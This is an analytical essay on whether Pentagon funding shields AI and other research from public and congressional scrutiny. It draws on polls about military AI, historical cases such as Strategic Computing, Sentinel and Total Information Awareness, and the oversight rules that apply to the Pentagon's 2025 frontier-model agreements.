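The F-35 result suggests that ignorance, one of Chomsky's two reasons for the public's silence, explains a good part of it, since a short briefing was enough for a majority to take a side. The result is weaker evidence about his other reason, lack of interest, because the respondents belonged to a survey panel and had agreed to read the material. Most voters will never read a briefing on fighter aircraft unless somebody arranges it. The respondents' opinions may also have been shallow, since a large saving is easy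 to support when another plane is available.

The exercise also bears on the role of jobs. HRANA's *Voters surveyed favor targeted Pentagon cuts, including reducing the Navy’s carrier fleet* reports that Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland programme, found that defence spending in a respondent's state had no effect on attitudes. By contrast, Bartels found that in 1980 and 1981 representatives from states with more Pentagon money wanted larger budgets, and that local economic interests also seemed to influence what voters wanted. If Kull's finding still holds, jobs protect weapons programmes mainly through companies and members of Congress rather than voters.

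### Military and civilian AI in the same surveys

It is safer to compare the same people's answers about military and civilian AI than to compare separate polls, because differences in method can easily produce a gap of ten points. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned a random sample of 1,397 American adults on 19–23 March 2026 and asked about both. The table gives results from the poll, which has a margin of error of 3.3 points.

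| Subject of the question | Answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose | 13% |
| Military use of AI in surveillance | 45% support, 44% oppose | 11% |
| An AI data centre in one's own community | 24% support, 65% oppose | 11% |
| Government regulation of AI | 13% enough, 74% not enough | 13% |
| AI in health care | 43% more good, 45% more harm | 13% |
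| AI in education | 27% more good, 64% more harm | 9% |

People were about as ready to answer questions on military AI as on AI in hospitals. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that military AI is as remote from the public as a missile, because the military questions were about what the armed forces may do with AI, and none was about a purchase, a supplier or a price. Anyone can answer a moral question, such as whether a machine should pick targets, without knowing anything about the Pentagon's contracts.

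Whether people answer also depends on how easy the pollster makes it to decline. Quinnipiac asked the same people whether those leading AI development represented their interests, and 46 percent chose the option of saying they did not know enough to answer. If the question about targets had included that option, many more than 13 percent might have given no view. Bartels used National Election Study data from a question with a similar option, "haven't you thought much about this", and he excluded people without an opinion from his district averages.

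More people are unsure when the questions are more detailed. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security. Only 8 percent did not know whether AI would make national security risks better or worse. When Gallup asked about five areas of military operations, including threat detection, intelligence analysis and the use of weapons, between 20 and 32 percent did not know whether AI would improve or reduce their quality. Among the AI polls, this comes closest to the difference between the total and the items, and it is in the direction Chomsky would have predicted.

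In the same survey, 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent were in favour. When Gallup added that other countries had developed them first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent opposed. Some of those who switched may hold a consistent view, that America should not start such a race but should not lose it either. Others may have had no settled opinion. Either way, officials who want support for military AI have a good reason to mention China.

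Support for human control is broader. On 6–8 March 2026, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, and asked whether the armed forces' rules should "require a human operator to approve the use of lethal force" by AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported that 73 percent said yes, 12 percent said no and 15 percent were not sure. In an earlier poll for the think tank ITIF, on 25 February, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision, as did 81 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans, according to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). Both polls took place during the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, when military AI was in the news more than usual.

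Whether the parties agree depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 56 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats supported using AI to select targets. Fox News found a similar split in spring 2026, when 52 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Republicans apparently see no conflict between letting AI choose a target and having a person approve the strike. A member of Congress would find clear support for a human veto but little other guidance.

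In YouGov's July 2026 poll, which covered both the defence budget and AI, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 24 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The remaining 11 percent or so had no view, slightly fewer than the 15 percent who took no side on the Pentagon's budget, but the budget question was harder and involved two large sums of money. Other recent polls also show concern about AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent held that view. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The question did not mention public money for the testing, so this support does not show interest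 in a testing institute's budget.

Data centres are the part of AI most like Chomsky's hospital. Among Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed one in their community, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent gave water use. The Pentagon's demand for computing power could therefore become a local issue, even if its contracts for AI models remain obscure. But neighbours may object to a data centre without knowing or caring whether the armed forces rent space in it.

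### An answer is not attention

Pollsters can measure salience more directly by asking people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. In Gallup's survey of 1–17 May 2026, lack of military defence, terrorism and the situation with China were each below 1 percent (Gallup, 2026). But so was infrastructure, although roads were one of Chomsky's examples of what people care about. The question measures what worries people most, and they may care a great deal about a road or a hospital that nobody is threatening to close.

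Gallup's polling from early 2001 shows that people can have an opinion on defence spending without considering it a priority. Only 2 percent had no opinion, and 41 percent said the country spent too little, the highest figure since 1981. President George W. Bush had just announced that he would not increase the defence budget for the time being, despite his campaign promise. Gallup's analysts expected little outcry because the issue was "of relatively low salience to the public".

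Counts of news coverage are a closer measure of what the public could know. Cambridge Blog's *Media coverage isn't as bad as you might think* (2022) describes a method that combines sentences about spending into a yearly signal and compares it with what the government spent. Coverage of defence, welfare and health closely followed changes in spending on each. *Information and Democracy*, a book from the same line of research, found that news coverage is a critical link between spending and the public's response to it. This supports Wlezien's explanation of why people keep up with the defence total. It is little help in explaining attention to individual weapons, because a reader can learn from a headline that the defence budget has risen but needs much more information to judge whether one system is worth its price.

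For military AI, a fair test would compare news stories and internet searches about a Pentagon contract with those about a civilian AI programme of similar cost over the same months. News coverage measures what people had a chance to read, while searches indicate that somebody wanted to know more. The searches would need careful interpretation, because the companies that sell frontier models to the Pentagon also sell them to the public. Most people who search for ChatGPT want to use it, so their searches don't measure interest in what the Pentagon pays for it.

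## Has the defence budget sheltered research from scrutiny before?

Earlier programmes, several of which funded AI, give some idea of whether Pentagon funding shields research from scrutiny, which polls cannot show. In some, officials or members of Congress used the defence budget for research that might not have been funded elsewhere. In others, people who had taken no interest in military research forced the Pentagon to change its plans. In each case, secrecy, fear of an enemy, local jobs and lobbying are possible explanations besides public inattention.

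### Breast cancer research in the Army's budget

In 1991 the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a campaign group, demanded an extra $300 million in federal money for breast cancer research, according to The Cancer Letter (2025), a newsletter on cancer policy. The civilian budget had little room for it, and a 1990 law that set separate limits on defence and domestic spending prevented Congress from cutting weapons and giving the savings to the National Cancer Institute. *Conferees Set $1.991 Bil. NCI Budget, Ax Earmark For Breast Cancer* (1992), in the same newsletter, reports that House and Senate negotiators dropped a sum reserved for breast cancer from the institute's budget that October but provided $210 million in the defence budget. The Army would therefore spend more on breast cancer than the institute would. The question of how scientists could apply for a grant appeared in the newsletter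 a week later.

The defence budget protected breast cancer research from competition with other domestic programmes but did little to shield it from scrutiny. Congress added the money openly because campaigners had asked for it. The Cancer Letter (1993) reported that Fran Visco of the coalition wanted the Pentagon programme to continue. Officials at the National Cancer Institute had told her that a huge battleship "cannot turn on a dime", and she saw the programme as a chance to design a new one. Experts from the Institute of Medicine advised the Army on the programme and later reviewed it. The Army received 2,641 applications for the first $240 million and made 444 awards, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997).

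Chomsky thought planners preferred military spending because it kept the public out. Here an organised part of the public chose the military budget itself, so lobbying explains the case much better than inattention does, and may also explain what happened later. The Army's programme grew to cover 34 other diseases, with a budget of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024. *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs* (Mendez, 2022) listed the programme's military relevance and its overlap with civilian research among the issues Congress might want to consider. In March 2025 Congress cut the programme's total budget by 57 percent, but breast cancer research lost only $20 million of its $150 million. The programmes for pancreatic, lung and kidney cancer were eliminated, although lung cancer kills far more Americans than breast cancer does.

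### Military reasons for AI research

Congress has also tried to push research out of the defence budget. In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, secured a clause in the fiscal 1970 defence authorisation act, known as the Mansfield Amendment, that barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield thought university scientists depended too heavily on the military. Physics Today reported in February 1970 that he objected to the Pentagon's plan to spend $311 million on the kind of basic research universities do, when the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that funds such research, had $277 million.

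The armed services then reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434 of them, according to the GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. These projects had been due to receive $8.8 million in 1970, about 2 percent of that year's research money. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of how to prevent tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors do not serve for long. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics. Senior Pentagon officials had not defined a "direct and apparent relationship", so reviewers disagreed. In one group of 200 Navy physics projects, the scientists closest to the work disqualified five, but their superiors eventually disqualified 47.

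A well-worded proposal had a better chance. The Navy had a separate category for projects that failed only because of a rewritable title or statement of purpose. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency that provided much of the federal money for AI, reviewed its own 403 projects and found that all qualified. The GAO doubted that several did, including a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer methods for behavioural scientists, which it thought might suit the National Science Foundation better.

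The amendment therefore did little direct damage to AI. The restriction lasted only a year, but *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a longer influence on AI funding. The Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply, and in 1972 ARPA became DARPA, the added D standing for "Defense". Larry Roberts, who managed computing research there, recalled that the agency stressed possible uses and played down theory when it described AI to Congress. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, went further. He wanted targets and dates for every project, and cut speech research when it missed its targets. Under him, the share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60 percent to about 40 percent. *Strategic Computing* also attributes the change to Vietnam, Watergate and Heilmeier's distrust of researchers who, he recalled, told him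 to fund good people and ask no questions.

Mansfield had wanted civilian agencies to pay for civilian science. To a large extent, scientists and officials instead learned to give civilian science a military purpose, and in 1983 DARPA did this on a much larger scale. Over the next ten years its Strategic Computing Initiative spent an extra $1 billion on chips, computer design and AI. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build up the whole field and expected useful machines to follow. His May 1983 draft listed a strong and competitive industry among its major goals, much as Chomsky's account of the Pentagon system would predict. Only $130.5 million of the $689 million it budgeted for the first phase was for military applications.

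Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think he could sell this to Congress. The May draft had already replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival, although a Japanese computing programme had helped prompt the American one. In September, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper told another DARPA manager, Lynn Conway, to rewrite the plan. The October version presented three military machines as the reason for the research: a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army.

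Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at a Xerox laboratory in 1981, did object. It warned that the research would lead to "killer robots" and to weapons that could act without a human decision. Other computer scientists doubted that DARPA could build what it promised, but they welcomed the funding. Roland and Shiman point out that the money was new, so it wasn't taken from existing projects. The "fire-alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz describe works badly in such a case, because the people best able to judge the plan stood to gain from it.

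Cooper and his staff promoted Strategic Computing openly, so secrecy cannot explain how it got its money. Better explanations are fear of the Soviet Union and Japan, and a research community that had good reason to support the plan. Public inattention may also have helped, since few voters would have noticed that a plan for a robot vehicle was largely a plan for computer science. The programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and DARPA moved its more successful parts into a new programme called high-performance computing.

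### Star Wars as industrial policy

The Strategic Defense Initiative was well known to the public. President Reagan announced it on television in March 1983 as a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, and it soon became known as Star Wars. *The case of the US Strategic Defence Initiative* reports that it grew into a six-year, $33 billion research programme, and treats it as the main instrument of American technology policy at the time.

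Critics at the time also noticed the industrial side of Star Wars. In 1985 Robert Reich, a Harvard political economist who later became Clinton's labour secretary, criticised it as part of an industrial policy run by the Pentagon. The researcher Rosy Nimroody made a similar argument in a report for the Council on Economic Priorities. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* reports her warning that the programme "could become our de facto industrial policy" and pull research away from civilian technology. She also complained that taxpayers in Detroit were paying for contracts in Silicon Valley, since most of the work went to a few states that already had large defence industries.

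Congress challenged the programme. For fiscal 1988 the administration asked for $5.7 billion, and House and Senate negotiators agreed on $3.9 billion, nearly a third less. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had doubted in 1985 that a shield could protect the whole country. In the Senate, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden questioned Cooper sharply about a system that might have to respond to a Soviet launch before any person could decide. Physics Today reported that by January 1987 few supporters or opponents expected the programme to outlast Reagan in its existing form.

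Intense public attention brought hearings, technical criticism and a large cut, but the remaining $3.9 billion for one year was still almost four times what Strategic Computing, a quieter programme, spent in ten. Fear of Soviet missiles best explains the size of the budget. The debate was mostly about whether the shield would work and what Moscow would do, so the industrial subsidy that Reich and Nimroody complained about was a side issue. This case supports only a weaker version of Chomsky's claim, that people argue fiercely about a weapon but pay less attention to the companies and research it supports.

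### Missiles in the suburbs

In the winter of 1968–69, residents of several American suburbs had strong opinions about the Sentinel missile system, although Chomsky wrote that the public has no opinion about the choice of missiles. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had announced Sentinel in September 1967 as a limited defence against Chinese missiles. The first plans included 480 Spartan and 192 Sprint interceptors, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

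Congress had raised few objections. I. F. Stone, a journalist and critic of the Pentagon, wrote in The New York Review of Books in June 1969 that a Congress "still comatose on military matters" had in 1966 voted extra money for missile defence that McNamara then refused to spend. In September 1968 Congress approved buying land near Boston.

Then people found out where the nuclear-armed interceptors would go. Army engineers had begun test drilling at five sites around Chicago, including one in the village of Westchester. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reports that a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed the drilling and alerted the Chicago press. Sidney Yates, a congressman from Illinois, testified on Sentinel before a House committee on 15 January 1969.

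Two weeks later the Army held a public meeting at the high school in Reading, a suburb of Boston. More than 1,000 people came through a blizzard, and many jeered the general who had come to explain the project, according to *Sharpners Pond*, a history of one of the Massachusetts sites. On 31 January Senator Edward Kennedy criticised Sentinel in a letter to the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird. On 5 February the Pentagon announced that it had stopped construction and stopped buying land.

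The stop was only a partial defeat for missile defence. Laird told the Army to continue research on it "without interruption", NZPA-Reuter's *Defence by A.B.M* reported. President Nixon had taken office in January and was reviewing defence strategy anyway, so the protests were probably not the only cause of the stop. A 1969 memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a replacement with fewer sites, further from cities, that would cost $8.7 billion through fiscal 1976, compared with $8.8 billion for Sentinel. Nixon called his version Safeguard, and Stone calculated that it would cost at least a billion dollars more than Sentinel. The suburban protests had helped move the missiles, but had saved taxpayers little, if anything.

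Local interest best explains the Sentinel case, but Reading's residents cared more about the warheads than about the benefits of a big construction project, contrary to what the jobs argument implies. This fits Chomsky's point that people ignore weapons that do not affect their lives, because Congress heard little about Sentinel until it affected people's neighbourhoods.

### Total Information Awareness

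In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. Its main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records, including credit card payments and travel bookings. The project was not secret, since Poindexter gave speeches about it and DARPA invited contractors to conferences.

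Congress nevertheless seems to have given the TIA system little attention at first. Neither the defence acts for fiscal 2003 nor the negotiators' reports that accompanied them mentioned it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Its cost was also unclear. A senior Pentagon official put it at $10 million for 2003, but that covered only joining the parts. The office's full research budget that year was $137.5 million, and its projects had cost $317 million over three years.

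A New York Times report by John Markoff brought the project to wide attention on 9 November 2002. Five days later the newspaper's conservative columnist William Safire wrote in *You Are a Suspect* (2002) that the government would record every purchase readers made with a credit card. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which defends the project, dates the project's defeat from that column. In January 2003 the Senate voted unanimously to stop the money until the government had privacy safeguards, according to Government Technology. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed the amendment. The final law made funding conditional on a detailed report by 20 May.

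Wyden then found that Poindexter's office was also spending millions of dollars on a website for betting on terrorist attacks. According to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), he said this gave him another incentive to end the TIA programme. In September 2003 Congress ended TIA's funding and told DARPA to close the office immediately.

The order of events strongly supports the idea that attention leads to control. The 2003 defence acts had not mentioned TIA, but Congress acted within months of the press reports. Fear of terrorism did not protect the programme, even though the reports appeared barely a year after the attacks of 11 September.

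Secrecy explains how the core of TIA survived. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows that the law that ended TIA allowed similar tools for foreign intelligence but described them only in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris revealed that an office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency had taken over the core of the system. He explained in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that the office had kept some of the same contractors and renamed the two main projects "Basketball" and "Topsail". PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* reports one contract worth $19 million and another worth $3.7 million. When Wyden asked intelligence officials at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects had continued elsewhere,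 General Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, offered to answer in closed session.

### What the reversals have in common

| Case | What drew attention | What officials or Congress stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969–70 | A Senate leader who objected to the military's role in university science | 434 research projects | About 98 percent of the year's research money and every ARPA project |
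| Sentinel, 1968–69 | Missile sites in named suburbs | Construction and land purchases | Missile-defence research and a replacement further from cities |
| Total Information Awareness, 2002–03 | The idea that the government would search every reader's records | The DARPA programme and its office | The core tools, under new names at the National Security Agency |

In each case, something besides the budget drew attention to the research or the weapon. Sentinel had a specific location, and Safire told his readers that they were the suspects under TIA. Mansfield could point to neither a site nor a victim, but he was the Senate majority leader. Critics with standing also helped in the other two cases, including the Argonne physicist and Wyden. A supplier's employees can have such standing too, as Google's did over Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Strategic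 Computing had knowledgeable critics, but it had no site or victims because its weapons did not exist yet.

A contract for an AI model is more like Strategic Computing than like Sentinel, because there is no site for local residents to oppose, and the people the model might harm may never learn that the armed forces used it. Data centres do have people living nearby, but the Sentinel protests suggest that these residents may be satisfied if the data centre goes somewhere else.

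These well-known cases are a biased sample. Journalists and historians write about programmes that caused controversy, while programmes that nobody noticed leave little record except budget tables. In the week that Congress ended TIA, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed to another programme that continued without the same controversy. Even Strategic Computing has a detailed history only because DARPA commissioned one. DARPA then withdrew its support, partly because critics might use an unfavourable account against the agency. Roland and Shiman, who wrote the history, got some of their best documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees.

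The GAO's 1970 report is more useful here than any of the scandals, because the services had to review all their basic research, whether or not anyone had complained about it. A senior Pentagon official told the GAO that top management had never before looked at this research in detail. Some of the disqualified projects had been running for 10 to 15 years. This is good evidence that military research that drew little attention could go for years without close scrutiny from senior management. It does not show that civilian research was scrutinised more closely, because nobody put the National Science Foundation's grants through the same review.

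## Which checks apply to military AI spending and which to civilian?

AI purchases allow a better comparison of military and civilian scrutiny than the 1970 review of research did, because the Army and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can buy the same model to draft the same kind of letter. Both need money from Congress, and the GAO can audit both, but the rules differ on what officials must publish, who can challenge a contract and who tests the product.

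### A purchase at the Pentagon

Military AI spending first appears in the justification books that the Pentagon sends to Congress with its yearly budget request. For a research programme, the books describe the planned work, list past and requested spending, and often name the contractors. Civilian agencies usually publish less about a single project. The Pentagon's software subscriptions are harder to trace because it can pay for them from operating accounts, which the books break down in less detail.

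The armed services committees and the appropriators both work from these books. President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, the 65th consecutive fiscal year with one, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Congress does not review most civilian agencies this way every year, and some of their programmes continue for years after their authorisations lapse. But the appropriators do not have to fund the amounts that the defence act authorises.

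The Pentagon can still move money between programmes afterwards. The defence committees must approve large transfers, but officials can make small ones on their own authority, up to roughly $10 million to $15 million in recent years, or less if the programme is small. A first order for an AI model can easily fit under that limit.

The GAO and the department's inspector general may each audit the purchase later. The GAO usually starts an audit because a member of Congress asks for it or a law requires it. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, can choose subjects more freely. The Secretary of Defense may stop one of the inspector general's audits if it touches on intelligence or operational plans, but Congress must be told. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs has no such power. President Trump dismissed both departments' inspectors general in January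 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also checks large weapons programs. The director's office judges whether the weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress before full production. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated the armed services' own testing and expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. With half the staff, the office will probably have to rely more on tests by the services, which want their weapons to pass.

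The cut may matter less for a chatbot than for a missile, because the office concentrates on large programmes. Congress also raised the thresholds for what counts as a "major system" in the fiscal 2026 act, from $115 million to $275 million for research spending and from $540 million to $1.3 billion for procurement, according to HKA, a consultancy. A $200 million research agreement would have exceeded the old threshold but falls below the new one, assuming that officials treat access to a model as a system at all.

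Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need a separate approval under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Senior officials must review them before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Software that only recommends targets needs no such review. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes Project Maven as identifying potential targets in imagery "for people to assess". A frontier model that ranks those targets or drafts the strike plan would also not need the review if a person gives the order.

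### The same purchase at Veterans Affairs

The VA's budget request goes to its own authorising committees and appropriators. The department normally buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which doesn't apply to other transaction agreements. Its senior leaders told the GAO that a contract under the regulation can take two years to award, by which time what the agency is buying is no longer innovative. A losing bidder can protest to the GAO, and a timely protest normally stops the work until the GAO decides.

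The current rules on using AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its likely effects and arrange an independent review. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that falls short.

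Civilian agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), they had to post the latest one by 28 January 2026. For each use, they list the problem the AI should solve, the vendor and whether the AI handles personal information. For high-impact uses, they also report whether anyone tested the system, whether someone independent reviewed it and whether people can appeal against its results. Officials may withhold an entry for legal reasons such as privacy, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

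These disclosures have large gaps. The inventory has no field for the cost of the AI. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, so a department that buys a chatbot for office work may disclose little more than that it has one. Agencies can also leave out most basic and applied research.

Agencies also do much of the checking themselves. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a testing requirement if the agency publishes a summary of the reasons. Vought also exempted small, short pilot projects that the chief AI officer has certified. A civilian agency could therefore try a frontier model with little more testing than the Pentagon requires.

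Civilian agencies do not always record the lessons of their AI purchases either. The VA used an AI system to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, but retired it in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. GAO found that officials had not written down what they learned, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

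### Where outsiders can see less

Some military programmes appear only in classified annexes to budget documents and committee reports. Congress used such an annex in 2003 to describe the tools that survived the end of Total Information Awareness. Special access programmes restrict information further, to a list of approved people. By law the Pentagon must tell the defence committees before it starts such a programme, but in exceptional cases the Secretary of Defense can leave one out of the regular reports and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Those few legislators might then examine an AI project closely, but journalists, rival companies and campaign groups could not.

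Less sensitive AI can also escape disclosure, because Vought exempted the whole Defense Department from the inventories and from the duty to publish an AI strategy. The exemption covers office software as well as weapons, and rests on the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023.

For a 2026 audit of AI purchases at four departments and agencies, the GAO chose 13 systems with 44 contracts and agreements between them. The auditors could start from the public inventories for the civilian agencies, but for the Pentagon they had to work with officials through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. GAO reports an estimate, based on the inventories, that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable figure for military AI because the Pentagon has no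 public inventory.

AI in a "national security system" has a wider exemption. The term covers classified systems, weapons, intelligence and military command, but not routine administration such as payroll. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that OMB excluded these systems from both of its April 2025 memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. President Biden had issued separate instructions for them in the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB instead refers agencies to the Defense Department's own policies, including Directive 3000.09.

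Some of OMB's rules still apply to the Pentagon. Vought exempted only the intelligence agencies from the testing requirements for high-impact AI, so the Pentagon must still meet them for systems outside national security. It must also publish summaries of any waivers. If it used a model to decide veterans' disability ratings or employees' dismissals, it would probably have to run the same tests as a civilian department. Most uses of a general chatbot would not count as high-impact at the Pentagon or a civilian department.

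The checks also depend on the type of contract. Congress first allowed other transaction agreements in 1989, for research at DARPA, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the Pentagon. Officials can negotiate the terms from scratch, which attracts companies unwilling to adopt the government's accounting system or hand over their intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) put prototype agreements at $2.1 billion for fiscal 2017, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending. It also warned that the department lacked the data to evaluate these agreements.

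Spending through these agreements has grown much faster than the data on it have improved. Pentagon commitments rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 Hegseth made the agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. Over the four years to 2024, prototypes accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion committed. The Pentagon could not tell the auditors how many prototypes had led to production, because it does not track the standard contracts that follow them. Earlier inspector general reports also found that poor data limited what the department knew about its agreements.

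Federal records can omit even the supplier's name. About half of the prototype money went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that usually share a manager. The records list one manager, Advanced Technology International, as receiving $15.5 billion over the four years, but it passed most of this on to members. A journalist searching the records by company might not find those members.

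Pentagon officials have good reasons to use these agreements, but some also recognise their drawbacks. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that had used them for prototypes and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said switching would help them see what contractors were spending and reduce the risk of paying too much. A company that sells access to an AI model may never reach that switch, because nothing has to be manufactured.

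Buyers can also learn from their mistakes, as Maven's managers did. The Pentagon first funded the programme without well-defined requirements to get the software quickly. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, so they wrote performance measures into the next contracts. On another project, the Army rejected a targeting-software proposal that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees. This check did not depend on complaints from outside the Army. But the Pentagon, like the three other agencies in the GAO audit, had no policy requiring officials to record such lessons.

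### Four agreements of up to $200 million

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI as well. Each company could receive up to $200 million. GAO confirms that all four deals were other transaction agreements.

The July announcement named the four companies and gave the ceiling and a general purpose. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning AI that carries out tasks in several steps, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The announcement did not list tasks or prices, or set a standard that the models had to meet. In June, DefenseScoop, a trade publication, had asked the office for details of the OpenAI deal. An official replied on condition of anonymity that the company would "prototype agentic workflows to address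 our hardest challenges".

A reader who checks public records for the size of the OpenAI deal could find figures that differ by a factor of a hundred. The Pentagon valued the deal at $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it committed just under $2 million at signing and expected the work to end in July 2026. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the money came from the fiscal 2025 research budget. HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract records, lists the same agreement as worth up to $1,999,999 and running until June 2027. HigherGov's figure may cover only the work ordered so far, while the Pentagon's may be the most it could order.

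The size determines which checks apply. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets the following rules.

| Expected cost or payments | Check |
|---|---|
| Prototype above $5 million | The agreement normally lets the GAO examine the company's records, with exceptions |
| Prototype above $100 million, up to $500 million | The head of the contracting office must justify the agreement in writing |
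| Prototype above $500 million | A more senior official must justify it, and Congress gets at least 30 days' notice |
| Follow-on production above $100 million | A senior official must justify it and notify Congress when making the award |

At its $200 million ceiling, each agreement required a written justification inside the Pentagon but no advance notice to Congress. A single agreement for the combined $800 million would have required notice. Four competing companies would naturally sign four agreements, so the separate deals do not show that anyone split the purchase to avoid Congress. If the Pentagon expected to pay OpenAI less than $2 million, neither the written justification nor GAO access to records was required. The GAO's access is also limited for agreements above $5 million. For example, it may have no right to see the records of a company that, in the previous year, signed no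 other agreement allowing a government audit.

Members of Congress could still learn about the deals from the press, the budget books or a briefing. The Pentagon also reports to Congress each year on its other transaction agreements, using figures it collects by hand from across the department. But a fast-moving software project may have finished its trial by the time the report arrives.

HigherGov lists the OpenAI agreement as "full & open", which suggests that other companies could compete for it, but they had few ways to challenge the award. The GAO does not normally hear protests over who wins an other transaction agreement, only complaints that the Pentagon exceeded its authority or should have used a standard contract. Oracle won such a protest in 2018 against an Army cloud-computing award. Congress has since made it easier for the Pentagon to give a company a follow-on production contract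 without a new competition. It may now do so if the original competition was open and the prototype succeeded, even if the first invitation did not mention a production contract.

Protesting a standard contract has also become riskier. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* describes a new rule for companies that already hold a contract and delay its replacement by protesting. If the GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis, the company can lose up to 5 percent of what it earned during the delay. The rule should discourage frivolous protests, but it may also deter a company with a weak but honest case. The Pentagon had already signed four of the leading frontier model developers, so there were fewer knowledgeable losing companies that might protest.

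The public knows little about how the Pentagon tested the models for these projects. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that officials had ignored known risks of using commercial models for military work. According to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, experimental and research projects may not require testing or a risk assessment, but Khlaaf considered both essential here because the announcement mentioned critical national security problems. The Pentagon might fairly answer that a prototype is a kind of test, but that defence weakens once millions of people can use the product.

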